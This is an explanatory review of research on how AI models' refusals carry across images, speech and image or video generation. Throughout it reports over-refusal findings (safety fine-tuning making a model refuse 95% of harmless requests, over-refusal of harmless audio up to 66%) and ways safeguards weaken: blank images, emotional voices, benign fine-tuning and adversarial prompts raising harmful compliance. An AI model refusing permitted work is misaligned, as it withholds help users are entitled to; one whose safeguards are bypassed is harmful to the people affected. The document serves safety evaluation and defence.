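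Adding a blank image makes some newer models refuse more and others refuse less, which doesn't fit the idea that the gap simply weakens text refusals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to 100 harmless requests that sound harmful. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-VL 8B, which the team ran itself without any outside filter, refused about 30 percentage points more often. For Pixtral 12B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 48% to 81%.

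Attaching an image makes the models refuse these users more often but gives limited protection against harmful requests. On a matched set of harmful requests, the blank image reduced compliance by 18 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but by only 5 or 6 for GPT-4o mini and Flash-Lite. The extra refusals also don't appear to reflect a sensible judgement that requests with images are riskier. Changing the blank image from white to black raised Flash-Lite's refusals by another 22 points, and telling the three affected hosted models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in refusals.

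An image can therefore make a model refuse more readily or less readily. The modality gap might still be part of the reason, but the explanation can't be just that a larger gap leads to fewer refusals.

### Or does the model see the risk and fail to act on it?

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests with harmless wording that become unsafe when paired with a picture. They call the resulting loss of safety cross-modal safety drift. The picture can be alarming by itself, or it can be as innocent as the words, with only the combination being dangerous. Qwen3-VL 8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests with explicitly harmful text but to only 53.3% of those where the danger depended on the picture.

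The team read 200 of the model's failures. In 37% of them, the answer showed no sign that the model had detected the risky part of the image. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky object but didn't treat it as a safety concern. For example, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave general advice about swapping its parts. Because a model can detect something without mentioning it, the true detection rate may be higher than 63%.

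Xiao and colleagues then compared pairs of requests with the same picture and the same underlying intention, one worded harmfully and one harmlessly. The model represented the content of both in similar ways, but only the harmful wording moved its activations strongly towards refusal. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, and harmful parts of the picture received 3.0% of the attention to the image. These attention figures are harder to interpret, because an image often takes up hundreds of tokens and a small object would get a small share anyway.

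A model can have the relevant information without using it in its answer. In Gupta and Chakraborty's *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), models answered ordinary questions about pictures, but began declining questions they had just answered when told to decline if unsure. Corrupting the image still changed the internal scores behind their responses, so the image was influencing the models even when they declined. The questions were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same thing happens with dangerous pictures.

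Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, asked VisionReasoner 7B to mark people in pictures in response to questions based on stereotypes. Its written reasoning favored refusal for 64.5% of the requests, but it marked a target for more than 99% of them.

Overall, the evidence on recent models favours the second explanation, that they often detect the danger in a picture but the link from dangerous pictures to refusal is weaker than the link from dangerous words. Li and colleagues' finding that text neurons support some refusals of pictures is consistent with this. In a sizeable minority of cases, the models still fail to detect the danger, and strengthening the link to refusal won't help with these failures.

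Natively multimodal models also had far more text safety neurons than visual ones, so adding an encoder to a finished language model can't be the whole cause. The modality gap could still be a cause, because a model trained on both text and images may represent them separately, and Li and colleagues didn't measure the gap in these models. Another possible cause is that developers train refusals with much more harmful text than harmful imagery.

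### Closing the gap in pretraining

If the modality gap is the cause, making it smaller should restore some of the refusals. Yang and colleagues tried this with ReGap, which changes how the connector between the image encoder and the language model learns. Normally it learns by helping the model to write captions. ReGap adds a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}+\frac{\alpha}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a-t_b\rVert^2$$

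The v's are the m image vectors and the t's are the n text vectors for one captioned picture, and α keeps the penalty about as large as the caption loss. The method needs no safety data and adds about 5% to the training time.

ReGap lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's average rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.8%. The language model without images gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of comparable text requests, so ReGap closed only about 15% of the gap. The other two models improved more, from 39.5% to 30.6% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's average score on ordinary visual tasks fell from 49.6 to 48.5. Combining ReGap with a more robust image encoder lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate to 33.5%, a substantial improvement but still far above the 12.4% for text.

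### Steering with directions learned from text

Steering changes a model's activations at run time without changing its weights. *VLM-GUARD* steers using directions taken from the language model inside LLaVA. It compares activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless text requests and finds the directions along which they differ most. If a new input lies on the harmful side, the method strengthens the part of its activations that lies along those directions.

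Steering reduced compliance with harmful requests from 34% to 6% when the request came with a blank image, and from 72% to 6% when the request required both the picture and the text. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly had already reduced the second rate to 10%. The experiment covered one model and measured answer quality only by fluency, so it provides little evidence of how often the steered model would refuse harmless requests.

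Xiao and colleagues designed their method, SRT, with more attention to that problem. It takes the model's average activations on harmful text that it refused and subtracts the average on risky image requests that it answered. It adds the resulting direction at a layer where this increases refusals of risky requests much more than of harmless ones. In Qwen3-VL 8B this was layer 16, just before the layers where refusals form. Training then adjusts the direction to keep its effect on 300 risky examples while changing the model's behaviour on 217 harmless ones as little as possible.

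SRT cut Qwen3-VL 8B's unsafe answers from 46.7% to 19.8% on SIUO, a benchmark of pictures and words that are innocent separately but unsafe together. The share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing everything. ShiftDC, an earlier method that tries to undo the shift images cause in a model's activations, only reduced the unsafe rate to 42.5%. This comparison also favours the second explanation, although SRT had the advantage of training on examples of the problem it was meant to fix.

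Two of SRT's tests were not fully independent of its examples. SRT cut unsafe answers on VLSBench from 34.1% to 1.5%, but its 300 risky examples came from that benchmark. Its harmless examples were the whole of MM-Vet, which was also one of the three tests of ordinary ability. The other two showed little or no loss. On one set of harmful pictures with harmless wording, the steered model still complied 64.5% of the time, down from 92.5%. Xiao and colleagues point out that SRT depends on the model already refusing reliably in text, because it takes its steering direction from those refusals.

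### What text training achieves without images

Steering transfers refusals learned in text by altering the model as it runs. Even without steering, text safety training seems to largely carry over when the harmful request is in words. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding a harmful picture to a harmful request lowered the average refusal rate by less than two percentage points. However, the tests used finished open models, whose developers may also have trained them on harmful image requests, and that training could explain some of the result.

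LLaVA-1.5 is a cleaner example because its refusals come mainly from the language model inside it. Even a blank image more than doubled its compliance with harmful requests. A direct test would add text-only refusal training to a vision-language model and compare its answers to risky pictures before and after, which none of the repairs described here does.

### Safety fine-tuning on images and its costs

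The more common fix is to fine-tune the model on unsafe requests that involve images, paired with good answers. This can easily make the model refuse too much or get worse at understanding pictures. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (Deng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on Qwen3-VL 4B and counted an answer as a success only if it was both safe and helpful.

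| Training | Success on hidden risks (SIUO and HoliSafe) | Success on harmless but alarming requests (MOSSBench) | Visual accuracy (MMStar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 29.3% | 64.0 |
| VLGuard | 40.8% | 8.0% | 47.2 |
| Think in Safety | 45.9% | 29.0% | 56.6 |
| SafeGRPO | 45.4% | 32.0% | 62.3 |
| SPA-VL | 50.3% | 36.3% | 59.7 |
| Intent-Privilege OPSD | 53.5% | 37.0% | 62.3 |

On all three measures, VLGuard did worse than no training. The safety scoring puts it at a disadvantage by counting a plain refusal as a failure even when refusing is reasonable, but that can't explain its loss of almost 17 points on MMStar. In a separate measurement quoted by Shayegani and colleagues, VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking's refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests from 21% to 95%.

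Deng and colleagues' own method, Intent-Privilege OPSD, uses two copies of the model. The teacher copy receives notes on what the image and text reveal about the user's intention. The student copy answers without the notes, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The notes must include only what the evidence supports. When the team gave the model existing notes containing guesses about hidden motives, before this training, the share of answers opening with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%. With the team's more careful notes, the share was 12.1%.

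The method needed only 1,447 safety examples, compared with SPA-VL's 30,000 preference pairs. The team also trained on 2,500 ordinary conversations about images, which did much to protect the model's visual ability. Without them, success on hidden risks fell only to 50.0%, but the MMStar score dropped to 52.4. Some of the damage from other safety datasets may therefore come from training on too little ordinary data.

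The format of the safety examples also affects what a model refuses. Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B to refuse two kinds of harmful request: questions to answer in words and instructions to mark a place in the picture. The refusal rate rose from 78.0% to 92.9% for harmful questions and from 9.7% to 96.5% for instructions to mark harmful targets. Accuracy at pointing to ordinary objects hardly changed, but the model refused more of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, 24.7% compared with 15.3% before. When the team left out the safety examples with answers in words, the model refused 55.0% of these harmless requests. When the team left out only the marking examples, the model refused 1.8% of the harmful marking requests, down from 9.7% before any safety fine-tuning.

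## Refusing harmful requests that are spoken

A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in text faces two problems when users speak to it. A user may speak a harmful request that the model would have refused if it were typed. Or the words may be harmless, but the request may be risky because of who is speaking, how they sound or what is happening around them. For example, a child who asks how to use a power drill produces the same transcript as an adult. Refusals learned from text mostly carry over to the first kind of request but not to the second.

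### The same words, spoken

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an early test of spoken requests to GPT-4o, which handled text, images and sound in a single network. OpenAI used a voice generator to convert its existing text safety tests to speech, played them to the model, and scored transcripts of the replies with the classifier it used for text. Replies were safe 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. The model avoided over-refusal 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio.

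OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o's text safety training had carried over to audio. But OpenAI had also trained the model on audio, so this isn't a clean test of whether the behaviour transferred. Some refusals have no counterpart in text, such as declining to identify a person by voice, and OpenAI trained those directly. An early version refused in 83% of the cases where it should have, and the released version in 98%.

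OpenAI stated several limits of the method. A voice generator can garble code and equations. Clean synthetic speech lacks much of what happens in real use, such as changes in intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. Scoring a transcript misses anything odd in the sound of the reply. Refusals didn't vary across 27 English-speaking voices from many countries, but OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that noise, echo and interruptions made the model less safe.

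*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison in English and Chinese, using the same requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. Some requests were plainly harmful. Others contained a credential, such as a password or card number, and asked the model to repeat, format, check or save it. The model was supposed to leave the credential out of its reply.

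| Model | Harmful requests refused, typed | Harmful requests refused, spoken | Credentials leaked, typed | Credentials leaked, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4% | 98.5% | 66.8% | 62.9% |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3% | 94.3% | 81.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0% | 98.2% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 92.2% | 68.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 92.1% | 23.9% | 77.7% |

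The spoken results are for clean audio. The refusal figures are for English, and the leak figures combine English and Chinese. The open models refused about as often in speech as in text. Both Gemini models refused more often in speech, although Gemini 3 Flash refused slightly less often in Chinese. Even with prompts designed to get around refusals, most models refused at least as often in speech as in text.

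Only the Gemini models leaked private information much more often in speech than in text. The open models leaked slightly less in speech, though they leaked a lot in both. The standard for a leak is strict, since a user who asks for help formatting their own card number may not consider the answer a leak, but that can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro leaked three times as often when the same requests were spoken. Failure to recognise the credentials doesn't explain the increase either, at least for Gemini 3 Flash, which identified sensitive content in 98.0% of clean English recordings and leaked it in 88.8%.

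Refusals probably carry over to spoken requests because audio-language models inherit them from the language model they contain. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) found in five models that the tendency to open with a refusal depended on the language model's middle and late layers. It depended very little on the features they tested at the point where audio enters the language model.

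### The speaker's emotion

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, kept the words and the speaker fixed and changed only the emotion. They synthesized 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities each. At least three annotators had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each emotional recording. GPT-4o then judged how often ten models gave harmful answers. Six of the ten show the range:

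| Model | Harmful answers, typed | Spoken, average | Spoken, safest emotion | Spoken, least safe emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% (angry) | 0.4% (sad) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 3.4% | 2.8% (angry) | 4.8% (disgusted) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 3.1% (sad) | 8.0% (angry) |
| SpeechGPT | 19.0% | 15.1% | 12.8% (angry) | 17.5% (neutral) |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7% | 28.1% | 21.7% (fearful) | 34.2% (neutral) |
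| SALMONN 13B | 48.5% | 73.6% | 70.8% (angry) | 81.0% (disgusted) |

Four of the ten models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and SpeechGPT, were safer on average in speech than in text. The spread across emotions ranged from 0.25 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The most dangerous emotion also differed between models. For SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT it was the neutral voice, so a test using only neutral speech would have shown their worst results but not MiniCPM-o's.

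Medium emotional intensity was riskiest for only five of the ten models, each tested on its least safe emotion, though Feng and colleagues report that it tends to be riskiest overall. Two other models were riskiest at low intensity and two at high. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 3.7% of moderately angry requests and 16.9% of very angry ones.

The results here depend more on the measure than on the emotion. For SALMONN 7B, the share of replies without a standard refusal phrase rose from 20% in text to 87% in speech, while the share of harmful answers rose from 24% to 28%. Most of the replies that replaced refusals therefore contained nothing harmful.

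### Risk that never appears in the transcript

For the second problem, Wang and colleagues wrote requests that would be fine from a sober adult in a quiet room, then changed only the audio. A child asks about the power drill, someone with slurred speech wants directions for driving home, an angry voice asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife, or an adult asks about graphic horror films while a child can be heard in the background. A filter applied only to the transcript can't catch any of these.

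A reply counted as appropriate only if it mentioned the cue and then added a warning or declined. To find out why models failed, the team ran two more tests. They asked each model directly about the cue (for example, whether the voice was a child's or an adult's), and they wrote the cue into the prompt as text.

| Model and cue | Recognised when asked | Appropriate reply to the audio | Appropriate reply with the cue in writing |
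|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, child in background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni (reasoning), child's voice | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni (reasoning), slurred speech | 81.6% | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni (reasoning), child in background | 96.0% | 49.3% | 68.0% |
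| Qwen3-Omni (reasoning), angry voice | 48.0% | 1.3% | 22.0% |

The strongest models can usually recognise a child's voice and can usually answer a child appropriately, but they don't adjust their answers when they hear one. In an extreme case, GPT-4o-Audio recognised slurred speech in 92.8% of recordings but responded appropriately in only 2.7%. Vision-language models often fail in the same way, identifying a dangerous object and then answering as usual. Anger is different, because both models in the table mostly failed even when the cue was in writing. Some weaker models could barely detect the vocal cues. Kimi-Audio, for example, recognised a child's voice only 1.3% of the time.

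These results probably overstate the models' performance, because every prompt included a reminder that the speaker and the background might matter. However, the scoring gives no credit for a careful answer that never mentions the child. The scoring also covers only recordings with the cue, so a model could raise its score by assuming more speakers are children, with no penalty for misjudging adults.

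Most of the speech was synthetic. Repeating four of the tests with human recordings changed the average scores by at most 3.2 points, but those tests didn't include children's voices or slurred speech.

A model that handles one kind of privacy risk well may handle another badly. Gemini 3 Pro leaked most of the spoken credentials, but when other people were audible during a conversation about something like a medical diagnosis, it responded appropriately 94.3% of the time, usually by warning the user and then answering.

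### When background sound makes a request harmless

Context can also remove a risk. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) paired speech that sounds harmful by itself with background sound that gives it an innocent explanation, such as a cooking show, a game or an emergency response. They built 500 recordings from 50 scenes, then varied the voices to reach 3,000. Human annotators checked a sample and judged 92.0% of the requests harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it.

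Across 12 models, over-refusal ranged from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Adding a written description of the background lowered over-refusal in every model, which suggests the models used the sound poorly.

A model with a low over-refusal rate may also refuse too few harmful requests. MiMo-Audio over-refused only 18.0% of the time, but its combined score implies that it refused about 41% of the same requests when they came without the background and were actually harmful. Qwen2-Audio refused about 83% of those.

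Yang and colleagues lowered over-refusal by 23 to 26 points in the three models they tested by prompting the models to work out the scene before answering. Steering the models' activations away from refusal also lowered over-refusal, but the models then refused fewer harmful requests, and the combined score fell.

Some of these refusals may be correct. Anyone can play a recording of a kitchen while asking a dangerous question, so background sound is weak evidence of good intentions. A developer might reasonably want the model to use background sound to interpret ambiguous requests but ignore it when the answer could do serious damage.

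### How harmless audio data weakens refusals

Developers often fine-tune an audio-language model on their own recordings, and this can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the recordings are harmless. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary spoken questions and answers, then measured how often they gave harmful answers to harmful spoken requests. In one experiment they selected the quarter of the data closest in meaning to harmful requests and trained two models on it, once as audio and once as transcripts.

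| Model | Harmful answers before | After training on transcripts | After training on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 2.12% | 20.19% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 16.35% | 9.42% |

Audio training on three quarters of the data raised Audio Flamingo 3's rate further, to 32.12%. Selecting data close to harmful content explains only part of the increase, since training on a random quarter of the recordings also raised the rate, to 13.85%.

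The rate for a third model, Kimi-Audio, rose from 4.62% to 87.12% in the worst case, but its results were erratic. Random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the data gave rates of 5.4%, 2.9% and 32.7%, so no single figure for this model deserves much weight.

Roh and colleagues attribute the opposite patterns to how each model passes sound to its language model. The audio encoder was frozen during training, so the damage had to come from changes in later parts of the model. In Audio Flamingo 3, a connector compresses audio into a narrow region of the representation space, far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Training on audio teaches the model to comply with inputs from that region, where its refusals were already weak. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on with little change, which keeps audio and text closer together. In that model, training on text does more harm than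 training on audio because it directly disturbs the region where the model learned its refusals. The separation between audio and text resembles the modality gap in vision-language models.

Measurements inside the models fit this account. In Audio Flamingo 3, the refusal signal in the late layers collapsed after audio training but remained after text training. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened it, text training more so. The evidence is still thin, because the two models differ in more than their connectors, and the refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni came from comparing 519 requests it refused with only one it answered. The account also doesn't explain why text training made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than it was before.

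Selecting the recordings furthest from harmful content kept Audio Flamingo 3's rate of harmful answers below its original level, but Qwen2.5-Omni's rate still rose in most runs. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests brought the rate close to zero on the main test for one badly affected version of each model. Such a prompt may also make the models refuse harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench*, a prompt stressing safety increased these refusals, in some cases to 100%.

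### Choosing what to test and train on

Converting existing text tests to speech is an easy first step, as long as the team also runs the typed versions on the same model. The tests should cover privacy as well as harmful requests, because a team that checked only refusals would have concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was safer in speech. Some recordings should include noise and strong emotion. The team should score the content of each answer, since a model can also give a harmless reply when it mishears the request.

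The most useful tests for risks that a transcript doesn't capture are pairs of recordings with the same words and one difference in the sound. They should include cases where the sound calls for more caution and cases where it calls for less, so that a model can't pass by warning everyone.

The right training data depend on why the model fails. If it can't recognise a child's voice when asked, it needs training to recognise such voices before more safety examples will help. If it gives the wrong answer even when the cue is written out, as happens with anger, developers can start with text examples of the right response.

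In the remaining case, the model recognises the cue but ignores it, and training can partly fix this. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that a short reminder to listen for such cues improved Qwen3-Omni's replies. They then trained the model to match, without the reminder, the word probabilities it produced with the reminder, using 1,000 recordings in which a child was speaking or could be heard in the background. Appropriate replies on VoxSafeBench rose from 14.6% to 40.3% without the reminder, and general ability barely changed. The gains extended to emotion, which wasn't in the training data.

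Results for children's voices improved much less, from 6.1% to 18.4%, and on a second model, MiMo-Audio, the gains on every cue were under three points. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also reports that training Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio to use vocal cues reduced the child-safety problem. Even so, an app for children shouldn't depend on the model detecting a young voice. If the app already has the user's age, it can include it in the prompt, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate of appropriate replies from 39.5% to 85.0%.

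Any later fine-tuning is a reason to rerun the spoken tests, even if the new data are harmless and text-only. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on transcripts weakened its refusals of spoken requests more than fine-tuning it on recordings did.

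## Refusing to produce harmful images and video

A chat model can answer a harmful request with "I can't help with that". A standalone image generator produces only pictures, so either it draws something else or the software around it has to refuse the request.

Unified models, which generate both text and images, could decline a request in words, but they often use partly different components for the two kinds of output. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. Janus-Pro generates an image as exactly 576 image tokens, so that output can't include a written refusal. Show-o2 generates text one token at a time but uses a flow component for images. BLIP3-o's developers froze its language model and trained a diffusion model to generate the images. Refusal training makes phrases such as "I can't" more likely, but none of these models produces phrases when it generates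 an image.

Harmful edits are even harder to refuse. The instruction "replace the juice with wine" is harmless if the photo shows an adult, but applied to a harmless photo of a teenager holding a glass of juice, it produces a picture of underage drinking. A filter that checks the photo and the instruction separately will pass both.

Images can also contain text, so a chat model's refusal to write dangerous instructions achieves little if the same product will put them in a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that testers asked the model for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to be potentially helpful.

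### GPT-5 in words and in pictures

UniSAFE tests 15 models on 6,802 requests. Lee and colleagues started from a harmful outcome and wrote a request for each task that could lead to it. Four tasks produce an image and three produce text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL 72B judged the outputs, and their average risk ratings had a 0.96 correlation with those of human raters. The table shows the share of harmful outputs.

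| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from a text prompt | 26.4% | 44.0% | 66.8% |
| Edit a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Combine two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | – |
| Draw and edit over four turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 60.2% |
| Answer a written request | 6.2% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Answer a request printed in an image | 5.5% | 26.5% | 46.1% |
| Answer a request split between image and text | 12.7% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

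GPT-5 produced harmful output at an average rate of 8.1% on text tasks. Lee and colleagues report an average of 32.97% on image tasks, but the four figures in the table average 30.4%. The published number is probably a copying error, since 32.97% is also Gemini's average on text tasks. With either number, GPT-5 was more than three times as likely to produce something harmful on image tasks as on text tasks.

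Some of that gap may come from the tasks' subjects. The text tasks include hacking and scams, while the picture tasks include copyright and people's likenesses, where it is less clear what a model should refuse. Gemini's column also combines two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures.

In the text tasks, GPT-5 mostly declined in its own words. In the picture tasks, every refusal by GPT-5 or Gemini came from the surrounding system, as an error or an empty result. This suggests that refusals in the picture tasks depended mainly on filters. But a filter can block a request before the model responds, so the models might have declined some of these requests themselves.

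A low rate of harmful pictures can also mean that the model is bad at following instructions. When combining two pictures, open models produced harmful results 27.6% of the time on average, compared with 39.2% for the two commercial models. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand the request.

### Does learning to draw make a model less safe?

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 harmful requests covering writing, drawing, editing and questions about images. A judge model, Qwen3-VL 8B, checks whether each output is harmful by itself and whether it is harmful given what the user wanted. For example, "Disconnect the red wire" is harmless unless the user is looking at high-voltage equipment. An output has to pass both checks to count as safe.

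The language model Qwen2.5 7B responded safely to 98.1% of harmful writing requests. The rate was lower for three unified models that started from it, at 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel. Qwen2.5 put 94% of its probability for the first word on refusal words, compared with 17% for Tar-7B and almost none for Bagel.

This shows that refusals can weaken when developers turn a language model into a unified one, but it doesn't show that learning to draw is the cause. DeepSeek-VL, which reads images but can't draw them, responded safely to 64.8% of the writing requests in its base version and 97.8% in its safety-trained chat version. Chameleon, a unified model with safety training, reached 99.8%, although Peng and colleagues couldn't test its drawing. A simpler explanation is that many kinds of extra training erode refusals, and that most developers of open unified models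 didn't restore them. Testing which explanation is right would require giving the same language model a similar amount of further training without any drawing.

Uni-SafeBench is more revealing about whether safety in text carries over to pictures:

| Model | Safe outputs, harmful writing requests | Safe outputs, harmful drawing requests |
|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | 16.2% | 76.2% |
| Emu3 | 17.3% | 70.8% |
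| Bagel | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Harmon | 79.7% | 72.3% |
| Tar-1.5B | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| Show-o2 | 89.4% | 65.9% |

The models differ by 73 points in writing but only 13 in drawing, and the model that is least safe in writing is the safest in drawing. None of them explicitly refused a drawing request, so their safe pictures must have another cause, such as drawing a milder scene or failing to draw the harmful part. For example, Peng and colleagues suggest that Bagel does well on privacy partly because it can't draw recognisable individuals. A model that could draw them would lose that protection.

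UniSAFE finds Bagel more harmful when generating images than when generating text, while Uni-SafeBench finds the opposite. The results differ even more for Show-o2's text, with 54.1% harmful answers in UniSAFE and 10.6% unsafe ones in Uni-SafeBench. The wording of the requests probably explains much of these differences. UniSAFE hides the harm behind an ordinary instruction, such as to translate or summarise something, while Uni-SafeBench draws on older collections like AdvBench, whose requests are openly harmful. Show-o2 seems to have kept refusals that work only on openly harmful requests.

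The two benchmarks also use different judges. When Peng and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a much larger judge, the share of outputs rated unsafe in context rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. I would therefore put little weight on either benchmark's absolute rates, or on whether a given open model appears less safe when producing text or images.

### Refusing early and checking late

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three places to stop a harmful picture. The chat model can decline to call the image tool, classifiers can block the prompt or an uploaded image, and a monitor can block the finished picture. OpenAI tested the two kinds of blocking with and without the chat model's refusals:

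| Test prompts | Unsafe outputs, blocking only | Unsafe outputs, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, blocking only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by a model | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On prompts meant to probe the limits, the chat model's refusals prevented a few unsafe pictures but also blocked many acceptable requests, probably in part because the model has to predict from the conversation what the picture will look like. On realistic prompts, its refusals had little effect on the number of unsafe pictures or of acceptable requests blocked.

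The Images 2.0 card reports results for the later layers separately. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and 685 of the results broke its rules. The prompt check caught 77.2% of those, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. The 3.9% that both missed is somewhat more than the 2.9% or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The checks still mostly miss different pictures, so running both is worthwhile.

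OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, describes an added check on the source picture and the prompt together, which addresses the juice-and-wine problem. On another set of adversarial prompts, 77.0% of the pictures were safe without blocking, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% were unsafe and would have reached the user. For sexual content, only 10.4% were safe without blocking, and the system blocked 89.1%. Neither of the 2026 cards reports how many harmless requests the system blocks, so the effect of the newer checks on ordinary users is unknown.

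### Harm that no single frame shows

A video can be harmful even if every frame looks innocent. One frame might show two people at the top of a staircase, and a later one, one of them lying at the bottom. Only the order of the frames in between shows whether that person slipped or was pushed. Sound can also make a video harmful, as when a false statement plays over ordinary footage of the person who supposedly made it.

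OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that scan a video's frames, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene. The description can record an event that no single frame shows. At launch, OpenAI didn't offer video-to-video generation in Sora 2 and blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through the app. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI set stricter policies for video than for images because of the added realism, motion and sound.

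To test the filters, OpenAI generated videos with a version of the model trained only to be helpful. For violence and gore, the filters caught 95.1% of the unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the acceptable ones. For self-harm, they caught 99.7% and wrongly blocked 5.4%. These results don't separate videos that contain a harmful frame from videos in which the harm depends on the sequence of frames, so a filter that judged frames one at a time might also score well.

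### Training the generator to draw something else

Developers can also change what the generator produces. SafetyDPO applies Diffusion-DPO to pairs of images in which the harmless one is labeled as preferred. The model learns to generate a harmless image from a harmful prompt, which is about as close as a standalone generator can come to refusing.

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, extended the idea to users with different limits. They simulated 1,000 users and had a language model write harmful prompts and harmless rewrites. The picture from the rewrite wins if the user's profile bans the subject, and the other picture can win if the profile allows it. A small added network (PSA) passes the profile to the generator. On Stable Diffusion XL, the results were:

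| Model | Unsafe pictures | Human-preference score (HPS) | Aesthetic Score | Match to prompt (CLIPScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% | 0.284 | 5.90 | 36.0 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.5% | 0.261 | 5.37 | 36.1 |
| PSA, most permissive profile | 39.0% | 0.302 | 6.05 | 36.4 |
| PSA, strictest profile | 9.6% | 0.287 | 5.51 | 34.3 |

The strictest profile removed most of the unsafe pictures, but it made pictures from ordinary prompts slightly less attractive and less accurate. The permissive profile produced better pictures than the original model. Lei and colleagues attribute the permissive profile's high quality to relaxed safety constraints, but the original model had no such constraints to relax, so the training pictures probably contributed too.

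The unsafe rates in the table come from prompts in PSA's own dataset, which favours PSA, but it also did much better on SafetyDPO's dataset, with 10.5% unsafe pictures against 44.8%. The bigger weakness is that PSA works less well on harmful concepts that weren't in its training. A vision-language judge found unsafe pictures for 12.4% of prompts about concepts from its training and 35.2% of prompts about new ones, compared with 85.5% for the original model on the new ones.

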